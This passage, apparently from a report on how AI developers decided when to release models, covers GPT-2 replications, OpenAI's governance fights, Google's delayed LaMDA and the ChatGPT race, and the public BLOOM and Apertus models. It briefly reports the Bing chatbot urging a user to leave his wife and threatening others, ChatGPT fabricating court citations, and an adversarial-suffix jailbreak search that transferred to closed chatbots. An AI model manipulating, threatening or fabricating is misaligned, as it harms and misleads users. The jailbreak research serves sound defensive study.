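In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They wanted to show that the work did not require a rich laboratory, and they thought researchers needed access to such models to defend against them.

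Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had built a version earlier that summer and announced that he would publish it, but decided not to after talking with OpenAI and others. The Brown graduates did publish theirs, so university affiliation did not determine whether a replication was released. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's final report on the project, covers both replications.

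Other developers had cooperated too. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size version. The company Hugging Face held back a large model, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who helped write OpenAI's May update, also wrote the paper on cooperation between AI developers discussed in the previous section. This voluntary cooperation lasted about six months and ended when two people outside the arrangement disagreed with it.

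A laboratory acting alone can delay others for longer when its model costs more to copy. In 2019, $50,000 was enough to copy GPT-2. Few graduates could have paid to copy GPT-4, so the decision to withhold a model like it rests with a handful of companies and whoever can influence them.

Leaks can shorten the delay further. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own computers, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

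Staged release also let OpenAI choose who could examine the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose the early testers. Testers could then publish unflattering results without fear that the developer would cut off their access.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders had discussed a for-profit company well before GPT-2. Musk had pledged $1 billion to the non-profit but gave far less, about $38 million according to PBS. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), which had an interest in making him look bad, he demanded control of OpenAI or its merger with his car company, Tesla, in 2017 and 2018, and left after the other founders refused. Musk's lawyers quoted a private note from November 2017 in which Brockman recorded a wish to become a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company with a social purpose. OpenAI replied by publishing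 more of the notes, which also show the founders discussing how to avoid a conflict with Musk.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and hiring, more than it expected to raise from donors. Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. A $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if the company became enormously successful.

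The non-profit's board governed the company, and investors had to accept that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. Microsoft's first investment, in July 2019, gave it no vote on the board. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023 and received a larger claim on OpenAI's future revenue. By then, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its computing power.

### The board crisis of November 2023

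On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors used its legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four, Tasha McCauley, later testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what he told them, according to Piedmont Exedra. Another, Helen Toner, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported.

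Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

The non-profit lost despite having full legal control throughout, because it could dismiss a chief executive but could not make engineers stay or replace Microsoft's computers. Money did not decide everyone's conduct, however. Sutskever held vested OpenAI shares worth $4 billion when he voted to remove Altman, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026), although he then changed sides and signed the employees' letter.

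### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI announced another restructuring plan in December 2024, which would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025 the capped-profit company removed the cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

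The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation kept more control than its share of the company would normally bring:

- it appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- its safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release;
- on questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.

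These formal powers are substantial, but at the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company were also its directors.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, testified that the non-profit had given up significant value in both the 2023 deal with Microsoft and in 2025, without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the non-profit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission the non-profit could not afford.

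### Musk's lawsuit and the documents on release

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the non-profit mission. He sought up to $134 billion and asked the court to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that it was Musk who had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it.

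After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury unanimously found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026), so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk said he would appeal.

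The case revealed more about release decisions than OpenAI had ever published. The exhibits include an October 2015 email proposing a safety board that would hold a "second key" to releases, according to The Verge's *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026). OpenAI later created an internal board to review new models. The most serious evidence concerns an attempt to bypass it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip this review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism reported. Murati made sure the board reviewed the model anyway, according to AI Directory.

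Musk's lawyers also claimed that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If this was the same incident, their account conflicts with Murati's on whether a review took place. A lawyer's claim is weaker evidence than sworn testimony, though Murati had left to run a rival company.

A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 made a similar allegation. It reported that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, and that Toner found from the documents that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* summarises the claim. Together, these accounts suggest that OpenAI had real review procedures by 2022, but that the procedures depended on senior staff insisting on them.

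### How much the legal form explains

The timing of events at OpenAI does not support a simple link between legal form and haste. Commercial pressure was real, and Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's investigation, describes a founding structure that collapsed under it. But OpenAI released the full GPT-2 eight months after creating the capped-profit company. In 2020 it withheld the weights of the next model, GPT-3, and sold access through an API, which served both safety and revenue. The non-profit still had full legal control when ChatGPT was released, when the incidents described at the trial took place, and when two teams working on long-term safety were closed in 2024, so the 2025 restructuring could not have caused any of this.

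Rising costs explain more of the change. Musk's $38 million would have covered well under half of GPT-4's reported cost, and OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. But this explanation assumes that OpenAI had to build frontier models. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there until 2024, testified that large amounts of compute were needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A non-profit could have studied other developers' models instead. OpenAI chose to compete at the frontier and changed its legal form to fund this work.

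Of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark left to found Anthropic, and Sutskever, Brundage and Alec Radford had also left by the end of 2024. Campbell said that OpenAI became more focused on products during her years there. That shift may have contributed to the departures, since people who disliked the new direction had more reason to leave. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the departures from the effect of the money.

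The capped-profit company probably mattered mainly because it gave employees and investors a financial stake in OpenAI's growth. That stake helped defeat the board in 2023, even though the board's legal powers had not changed. The Foundation now has a financial stake too. Its shares are worth about $200 billion, so it would lose about $2 billion if stopping a release reduced the company's value by 1%.

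## ChatGPT, Google and Microsoft in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then, Google had had a comparable program, LaMDA, for at least eighteen months and had repeatedly decided not to release it. Google announced a public chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing, the next day. These ten weeks are the usual example, and a good one, of competition making companies hurry. The previous eighteen months fit this pattern less well, because Google wanted profits then too and still kept its chatbot private.

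### Why Google kept LaMDA private

LaMDA began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Much of what the public knows about its early history comes from Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation that relied largely on current and former employees. De Freitas's team trained a chatbot called Meena on 40 billion words of social-media conversation and described it in a 2020 paper. They asked to release it at least in a restricted form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leadership refused, saying Meena fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project.

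Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the model more data and compute and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations with it. De Freitas and Shazeer wanted a public demonstration, access for outside researchers, and a place for LaMDA in Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. Google tested LaMDA in Assistant internally but did not release it. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found a chatbot company, Character Technologies.

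Errors were one reason Google held back LaMDA. Tools built on it sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist, and Google's scale would have multiplied such errors. If each Google Assistant user had asked LaMDA one question a month, and one answer in a thousand had been false or offensive, Google would have delivered 500,000 bad answers a month.

Google also feared for its reputation. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler, and some Google employees worried about a repeat. In mid-December 2022, with ChatGPT already popular, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor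 to ChatGPT*, which relied on a CNBC report.

The search business gave Google another reason to wait. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned most of its nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue from search advertising. Android Authority pointed out when ChatGPT appeared that a Google chatbot could reduce this income, because someone who gets a direct answer has less reason to look at a page of links and advertisements. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time and later became head of Microsoft's AI division, remembers colleagues raising this objection as well as objections about safety. He told ITPro that perhaps half the people there were "brutal skeptics".

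Each of these reasons is both commercial and cautious. A false answer misleads the user, and it also weakens the trust that brings people back to Google's search engine. At an antitrust trial in 2023, each side stressed one of these motives. The US Justice Department argued that Google had held back its chatbot technology for fear of losing its monopoly in search. Google's search chief, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified that releasing it was "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about false and toxic output. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) explains that the government needed to show harm to consumers, and that deliberately delaying technology would count as harm. Google needed an innocent explanation for the same delay. The judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, but he based this on its payments to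 be the default search engine on phones and browsers, so the ruling did not settle why LaMDA stayed private.

### The incumbent's incentive to wait

An established company can gain by waiting even if it doesn't care about safety. In the earlier worked example, a company weighs the accident costs that testing saves, r × L, against the costs of delay, d + q × V. An incumbent has something else to protect. Let K be the profit on its existing product that the new one would take away during the three months of testing. The incumbent waits if

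r × L + K > d + q × V

Economists call this the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A monopolist gains less than a newcomer from a new product because the product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

Suppose K is 20 and the other invented numbers stay the same. With no rival, waiting saves the incumbent 28 and costs it 5, so it waits. Once a rival releases a similar product, customers start leaving the incumbent's old product whatever the incumbent does. K then falls towards zero, and the incumbent releases at once, like the company with a close rival in the earlier example, even though its desire for profit hasn't changed.

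In this example, the incumbent would have waited at first even if testing did nothing for safety, because 20 is more than 5. An outsider who sees only the delay therefore cannot tell whether caution contributed to it. Google's conduct up to November 2022 fits Raghavan's account and the Justice Department's equally well.

A chatbot that damaged search advertising in general would have hurt Google far more than Microsoft, which had a small share of the search market and earned much of its money from workplace software. The new models could also improve that software. Fortune (2023) noted that the benefits were less clear to Google.

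### Anthropic's unreleased model

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The company wrote that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between it and the best public models was smaller.

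Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more dramatic account on a podcast in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports him saying that the company had feared starting an arms race, and that holding Claude back was "very commercially expensive". The fear of a race fits what Anthropic wrote in 2023. The cost is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether a chatbot from a little-known company would have caught on as ChatGPT did. Amodei also had a reason to tell the story this way by 2026, when Anthropic was selling itself partly on its concern for safety.

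Even so, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of caution than Google's, because Anthropic had investors to impress and no older product to protect (K was zero, in the terms above). Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, co-wrote a 2023 paper that described the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic would not join in cutting corners.

Anthropic withheld its model to avoid a race but failed to prevent one. In some of the race models discussed earlier, a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly promising to go slowly itself, but Anthropic explained its restraint publicly only after ChatGPT was out. Before then, word of Anthropic's model may have helped start the race. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch a chatbot after word spread among the staff that Anthropic was building one.

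### From Galactica to Bing

Meta, the owner of Facebook, was the first large company to release a language model to the public that autumn. In mid-November 2022 it opened a demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised it as able to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Users soon found that it produced false statements in convincing scientific prose, and Meta closed the demonstration on 17 November, after three days, according to VentureBeat. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it", and added "Happy?", in a post reproduced by Stuff. The Conversation reported that the model's code stayed available for anyone to use.

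ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks later and also produced plausible falsehoods, but OpenAI kept it online. Presentation probably explains part of the difference in public reception. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where a false citation is a serious fault, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview. Meta also had little to lose by withdrawing its demonstration, which earned it no money.

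OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to attract so many users so quickly. The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023). Some employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

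Google's leaders at first defended their caution. At the December staff meeting, Dean said that Google wanted language models in its products but that it was "super important we get this right". By 21 December the New York Times was reporting a "code red" inside the company, and a Google executive had told the newspaper that the response to ChatGPT was make or break, according to Hemmadi's *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (2022). Pichai moved several teams onto AI products, and Google planned to unveil 20 of them in 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). The change of plan is more certain than the "code red", which Pichai later denied issuing, according to the Wikipedia article *Google Gemini*.

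On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and opened it to selected testers. Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day. Pollack Media reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "The race starts today" and promised to "move fast". He also spoke of making Google dance. Pastis (2023) reported that when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was asked about this in June, he suggested Nadella had said it so that journalists would ask Pichai about it.

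Google's advertisement for Bard showed an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. When the mistake became widely known on 8 February, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% in a day, according to Bouchard, who writes about AI research. The fall reduced the company's market value by roughly $100 billion.

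Investors seem to have penalized Google for carelessness, and the fall in its parent company's share price confirmed that the reputational risk Pichai had described in December was real. But Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained factual errors, and its shares did not fall comparably. Investors may have been reacting less to one wrong answer than to signs that Google was losing its hold on search. If so, they were penalizing Google for being late as well as for being wrong, and other companies could have concluded either that they should release sooner or that they should check their products more carefully.

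Bing's worst failures came in long conversations. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, published a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users received insults and threats. Microsoft called the product a work in progress and, ten days after the launch, limited users to five questions per conversation and fifty a day. It relaxed the limits as it made changes. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released under its own name.

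### How far competition moved the date

The clearest evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's standard for releasing products is Google's own explanation. In early 2023 the company said that it often reassessed its conditions for release, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google gave a change in the market as its reason and did not claim that the chatbot had become safe enough.

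The technology had not changed much either. Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model that Pichai and Dean had described as too risky less than two months before. According to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*, Pichai said in 2026 that the earlier internal version was "a lot more toxic" and needed more reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model towards answers people rate highly. Google may have made some of those adjustments over the winter, but it seems unlikely that it would have finished them in the same ten weeks without ChatGPT.

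Later accounts describe a similar rush. Google gave a team 100 days to build a ChatGPT competitor, according to a 2025 Wired investigation summarised by Quartz. Sissie Hsiao, who led the work, remembered the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, described an order to add generative AI within months to every Google product with more than a billion users. Executives still sounded careful in public. In the month of the "code red" reports, Google's James Manyika warned of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" from such technology (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

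Google would probably have released a chatbot before long anyway. In 2022 it had offered the public a restricted version of LaMDA through its AI Test Kitchen app, which attracted little interest. It had also been demonstrating AI search tools internally since early that year. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, says the company considered a release in May 2022 but dropped the plan when his claims caused controversy. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", according to NDTV.

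Pichai's estimate deserves some scepticism, because it makes Google look less slow and because Google had been turning down releases since 2020. Lemoine's account is also a recollection, from someone in a dispute with the company. But Google's release of the restricted version was public, and other companies were releasing chatbots too, including Character Technologies, which opened its own to the public in 2022. ChatGPT therefore probably brought Google's release forward by between a few months and a year or so. It may have had a larger effect on how many products Google rushed to change and how finished they had to be.

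Google kept a higher standard for releasing AI in search than for its chatbot, Bard. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023, but in October it still offered AI answers in search only to people in the United States, India and Japan who opted in, and it warned them about the answers' limitations. Bard was a separate website with no revenue to protect. In search, a bad answer or a lost click on an advertisement could do Google far more harm, so it had both cautious and commercial reasons to go slowly there.

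In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because Google's newer chatbot, Gemini, was gaining on ChatGPT, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI by then had the established product, and it reacted to Gemini much as Google had reacted to ChatGPT.

### Harm and learning from public use

The releases of that winter caused no known catastrophe. Bing's messages upset some users, and Bard's mistake mainly hurt Alphabet's shareholders. The chatbots' false statements did more lasting damage. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a legal brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Extra months of testing would probably not have prevented this, because OpenAI already knew that its models produced false statements but did not know how to fix the problem. Clearer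 warnings could have reduced the harm, but OpenAI could have avoided it only by withholding ChatGPT for years.

Haste better explains Bing's hostility. Testers who held long conversations with it would probably have found the problem, and Microsoft needed only days to impose a limit on length. It could have started with that limit and raised it gradually.

Microsoft learned from public use how people behaved with a chatbot when nobody had told them what to test, and it could correct the product at once because Bing ran on its own computers. OpenAI learned that demand was far greater than its staff had guessed. But the companies already had much of the important information before they released their chatbots, and they released them anyway. Google knew from internal trials that LaMDA invented restaurants, and Galactica had publicly produced fluent falsehoods two weeks before ChatGPT came out.

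Google's refusal to release LaMDA could not stop the engineers who knew how to build such a system from leaving and selling one themselves. De Freitas and Shazeer founded Character for this reason, and Google rehired both in 2024. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging that her son's attachment to one of Character's chatbots had contributed to his suicide. The companies later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether she was right.

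## Models built by universities and public bodies

Publicly funded researchers have built large language models, including BLOOM, released in July 2022, and Apertus, released in September 2025. Like OpenAI at the time of GPT-2, they had no product to sell, so they could have spent a long time on safety tests. They took unusual care over training data and documentation, but they published the finished models without a long delay and in a form that nobody can withdraw.

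### Two models trained on public supercomputers

BigScience, the research group behind BLOOM, began in 2021. Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, and several language researchers in France had won a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French state. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed directly. They came from 38 countries and included lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists. BigScience estimated that the computing would have cost $2 million to $5 million at commercial prices.

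BLOOM was not a purely public project. Hugging Face did not charge for it, but had a commercial interest in an open release because the company earns money from services built around openly shared models.

The language model Apertus had fewer links to business. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. The wider Swiss AI Initiative, which they launched in December 2023, involves over 800 researchers, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. *Apertus*, the technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), credits about 100 people. The board that oversees the federal institutes provided the money, and the supercomputing centre gave over 10 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) for Apertus and some more specialised models, according to EPFL's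 *Apertus*.

| | BLOOM | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| **Project began** | 2021 | December 2023 |
| **Public release** | July 2022 | September 2025 |
| **Parameters, largest version** | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| **Training text** | 366 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| **Human languages** | 46 | 1,811 |
| **Chips used at once** | 384 | up to 4,096 |
| **GPU-hours, main training run** | 1.1 million | about 6 million |
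| **Operations** | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| **Licence** | free, with 13 restrictions on use | Apache 2.0, with almost no restrictions |

The number of operations for BLOOM comes from the rule of thumb in the first section, and the number for Apertus is its builders' estimate. Apertus took about 17 times as much computation as BLOOM, although it has fewer than half as many parameters.

### Care over training data

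BigScience asked people who spoke each language to choose the sources. Any group of three or more fluent participants could add a language if they agreed to select its texts. BigScience asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper Le Monde, and kept the sources separate so it could follow each one's terms. It could publicly share 223 of the 498 datasets it used. However, 38% of the text came from a general crawl of the web, and BigScience ran out of time to set up the international body it had wanted to govern the data.

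The Swiss team paid more attention to consent. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors to stay away, and many sites added such instructions only after AI developers had copied their pages. In January 2025, the team checked these files for up to two million of the sites that supplied the most text. If a site refused AI collectors by then, the team deleted its pages from the whole collection, which went back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a site had no such file or was offline, the team kept its text.

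The team also removed email addresses and bank account numbers, and dropped the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages. Leaving some tokens out of the loss calculation during training largely stopped Apertus from repeating text word for word, even text it had seen 128 times.

These choices suited the builders' incentives. A university gains little from training on a few per cent more text, while a lawsuit could cost it money and weaken its public support. The Swiss team also wanted its model to comply with the data rules in the European Union's AI Act. A company competing for customers loses more by discarding text, which may be one reason for the looser attitude to copyright that Chesterman and Loy complain about.

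### Performance against company models

In English, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier. It was less accurate than OPT, a model of nearly the same size that Meta had released two months earlier. BLOOM solved 15.5% of a set of short programming problems at the first attempt, while OpenAI's much smaller Codex solved 28.8%. BLOOM was better than OPT at summarising text in several languages, but it could barely translate between Swahili and Yoruba, which made up very little of its training text.

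BLOOM was also too large for the amount of text it was trained on, about two tokens per parameter. In March 2022, with training under way, researchers at DeepMind reported that a ratio of about twenty was best. BigScience added 25 billion tokens to the training data but kept the model at its planned size.

Apertus allows a fairer comparison, because in 2024 Meta trained a Llama model of the same size on about the same amount of text. The table compares the chat version of Apertus with Meta's later Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using results from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, given as percentages.

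| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge (MMLU)** | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| **Mathematics (MATH)** | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| **Programming, ten attempts (HumanEval)** | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| **Following instructions (IFEval)** | 75.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| **Common sense, several languages (HellaSwag)** | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| **Harmful requests that succeed (HarmBench, lower is better)** | 31.9 | 38.8 | 10.6 |

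Llama and Qwen were both at least nine months old when Apertus came out, and companies' best closed models were stronger still.

Apertus and Llama used similar amounts of computing in their main training runs, so this cannot explain the gap between them. The Swiss team points out that most other models, unlike Apertus, had gone through additional reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and programming. This explains only part of the gap, because Apertus already trailed Llama by about 11 points on general knowledge before either had any chat training. It trailed by 8 points even on questions about Switzerland. The larger share of non-English text in Apertus's training data may have contributed.

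The team also suspects that it set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, too low. It blames the project's "tight schedule" for the lack of further experiments. So a developer with no customers can still run short of time, and more computing power alone would not have closed the gap.

### Safety checks and speed of release

BigScience finished training BLOOM in early July 2022 and released it on 12 July. The model's main safeguards were detailed documentation and the 13 restrictions in its licence. The restrictions give BigScience grounds to object to misuse, but it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

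BigScience also tested the model for bias using pairs of sentences that differed only in the social group they described. BLOOM chose the stereotyped sentence about half the time in both English and French. Le Scao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of little bias, but a model that could not tell the sentences apart would get the same score. They warn that the test could not cover every use.

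The Swiss team tested Apertus on public safety benchmarks and checked by hand for some serious risks, including weapons, medical disinformation, and propaganda in languages that safety researchers rarely study. It found room for improvement but nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release". It also set up a public system for reporting faults and warned users to test the model further before building anything on it.

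The team chose not to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Anyone with the weights and enough skill can remove such protection with further training, so the team left the job to whoever builds a product on Apertus. On HarmBench, 10.3% of direct requests for harmful help succeeded, as did 36.2% of requests that used simple jailbreaks. Better resistance would still have prevented some casual misuse, because most people never retrain a model.

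Academics have sometimes released models quickly. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with researchers. They generated 52,000 instructions and answers with an OpenAI model and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA further on them, for less than $600 in total. On 13 March they opened a public demonstration and published the examples and code, warning that Alpaca still produced false and toxic statements.

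About a week later, the Stanford team closed the demonstration, citing the cost of hosting it and the weakness of their content filter. By then anyone could copy the method, and someone had leaked LLaMA's weights online earlier that month. The priority rule, which gives credit to whoever publishes first, may help explain why the team published so quickly. Other groups published similar chatbots within three weeks, so the team would have lost much of the credit if they had waited long.

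### Open weights and outside scrutiny

Universities have a practical reason to publish weights. A company that sells access to its models already has computers to run them on and staff to watch for abuse, but a university seldom does. A separate organisation runs Apertus for the public and set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours to do so, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). Letting people download the weights costs the developer almost nothing, so a developer without revenue is drawn to the one kind of release that it cannot reverse. The Swiss partners have since published a successor, described in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, but people can go on using the first version, whatever its faults.

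In return, outsiders can examine the model closely. The Swiss team published its code, copies of the model saved during training, and scripts that recreate the training text. It had also inserted passages from old books into that text, each a known number of times, so researchers could measure what the model memorised. Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on a closed model because they do not know what text it learned from.

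Open weights have also helped researchers find faults in company products. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a program to search for strings of characters that made a chatbot answer harmful requests. The search requires access to a model's weights, so they ran it on open-weight models, including Vicuna, a chatbot that several universities had built soon after Alpaca. Many of the strings also worked on closed products such as ChatGPT and Bard. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, but attackers could have used the same models to find the weakness without telling anyone.

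For Apertus, the gain in scrutiny probably outweighs the added danger. More capable open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba were already available, so a criminal gained little from one more. The same goes for BLOOM, which was weaker than its size suggests. But this argument holds only because both models trailed the frontier. If a public laboratory published the weights of a frontier model, it would spread new abilities irreversibly, and its lack of a profit motive would not reduce the danger.

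### What universities add to safety research

Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should not try to compete with companies at the frontier of AI. They think universities should instead judge the quality of research, check whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests.

The largest study is *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, by Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024). They compared about 680,000 papers by companies that held at least one AI patent with about 5.3 million papers by 100 leading American universities, from 2010 to 2022. "Responsible AI" meant research on the ethical and social effects of AI and on how to design and use it with those effects in mind. Of the companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published some on responsible AI. Leading AI companies produced less of it than leading universities,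 and their papers covered fewer topics. Company patents rarely cited responsible AI research.

The 34.5% figure covers every company with an AI paper, most of which have never built a frontier model, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google. Ahmed and colleagues note that some companies publish as much responsible-AI research as elite universities, and they cite Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies doing substantial work. Their data stop in 2022 and leave out anything a company keeps private or posts only on its own website. Patents are a weak guide to influence because an engineer can act on a finding about bias without patenting anything.

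In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. They paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The researchers also found little work on medical and financial uses, misinformation, or features that make a product addictive.

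Companies have commercial reasons for this pattern. Alignment research makes a chatbot more useful to customers, whereas a study showing that the chatbot is addictive could reduce sales or help someone sue. Universities are better placed to study such harms, and much of this work needs volunteers more than computing power, but volunteers are also hard to get. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviewed 17. The main obstacles to research with human subjects were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers also tended to value such studies less. Most recruiting was through one conference, so the sample may not represent the whole field.

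Academic research also depends partly on the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with only public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with no stated funding. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

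These figures do not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may fund groups that were already strong. They are minimums, since they include only funding that authors acknowledged. Public and non-profit bodies supported far more papers, about 51%. The study did not analyse safety research separately, but Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers about AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to a large technology company. Those ties are a more serious concern because these papers are the most likely to criticise such companies.

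### Public computing for researchers

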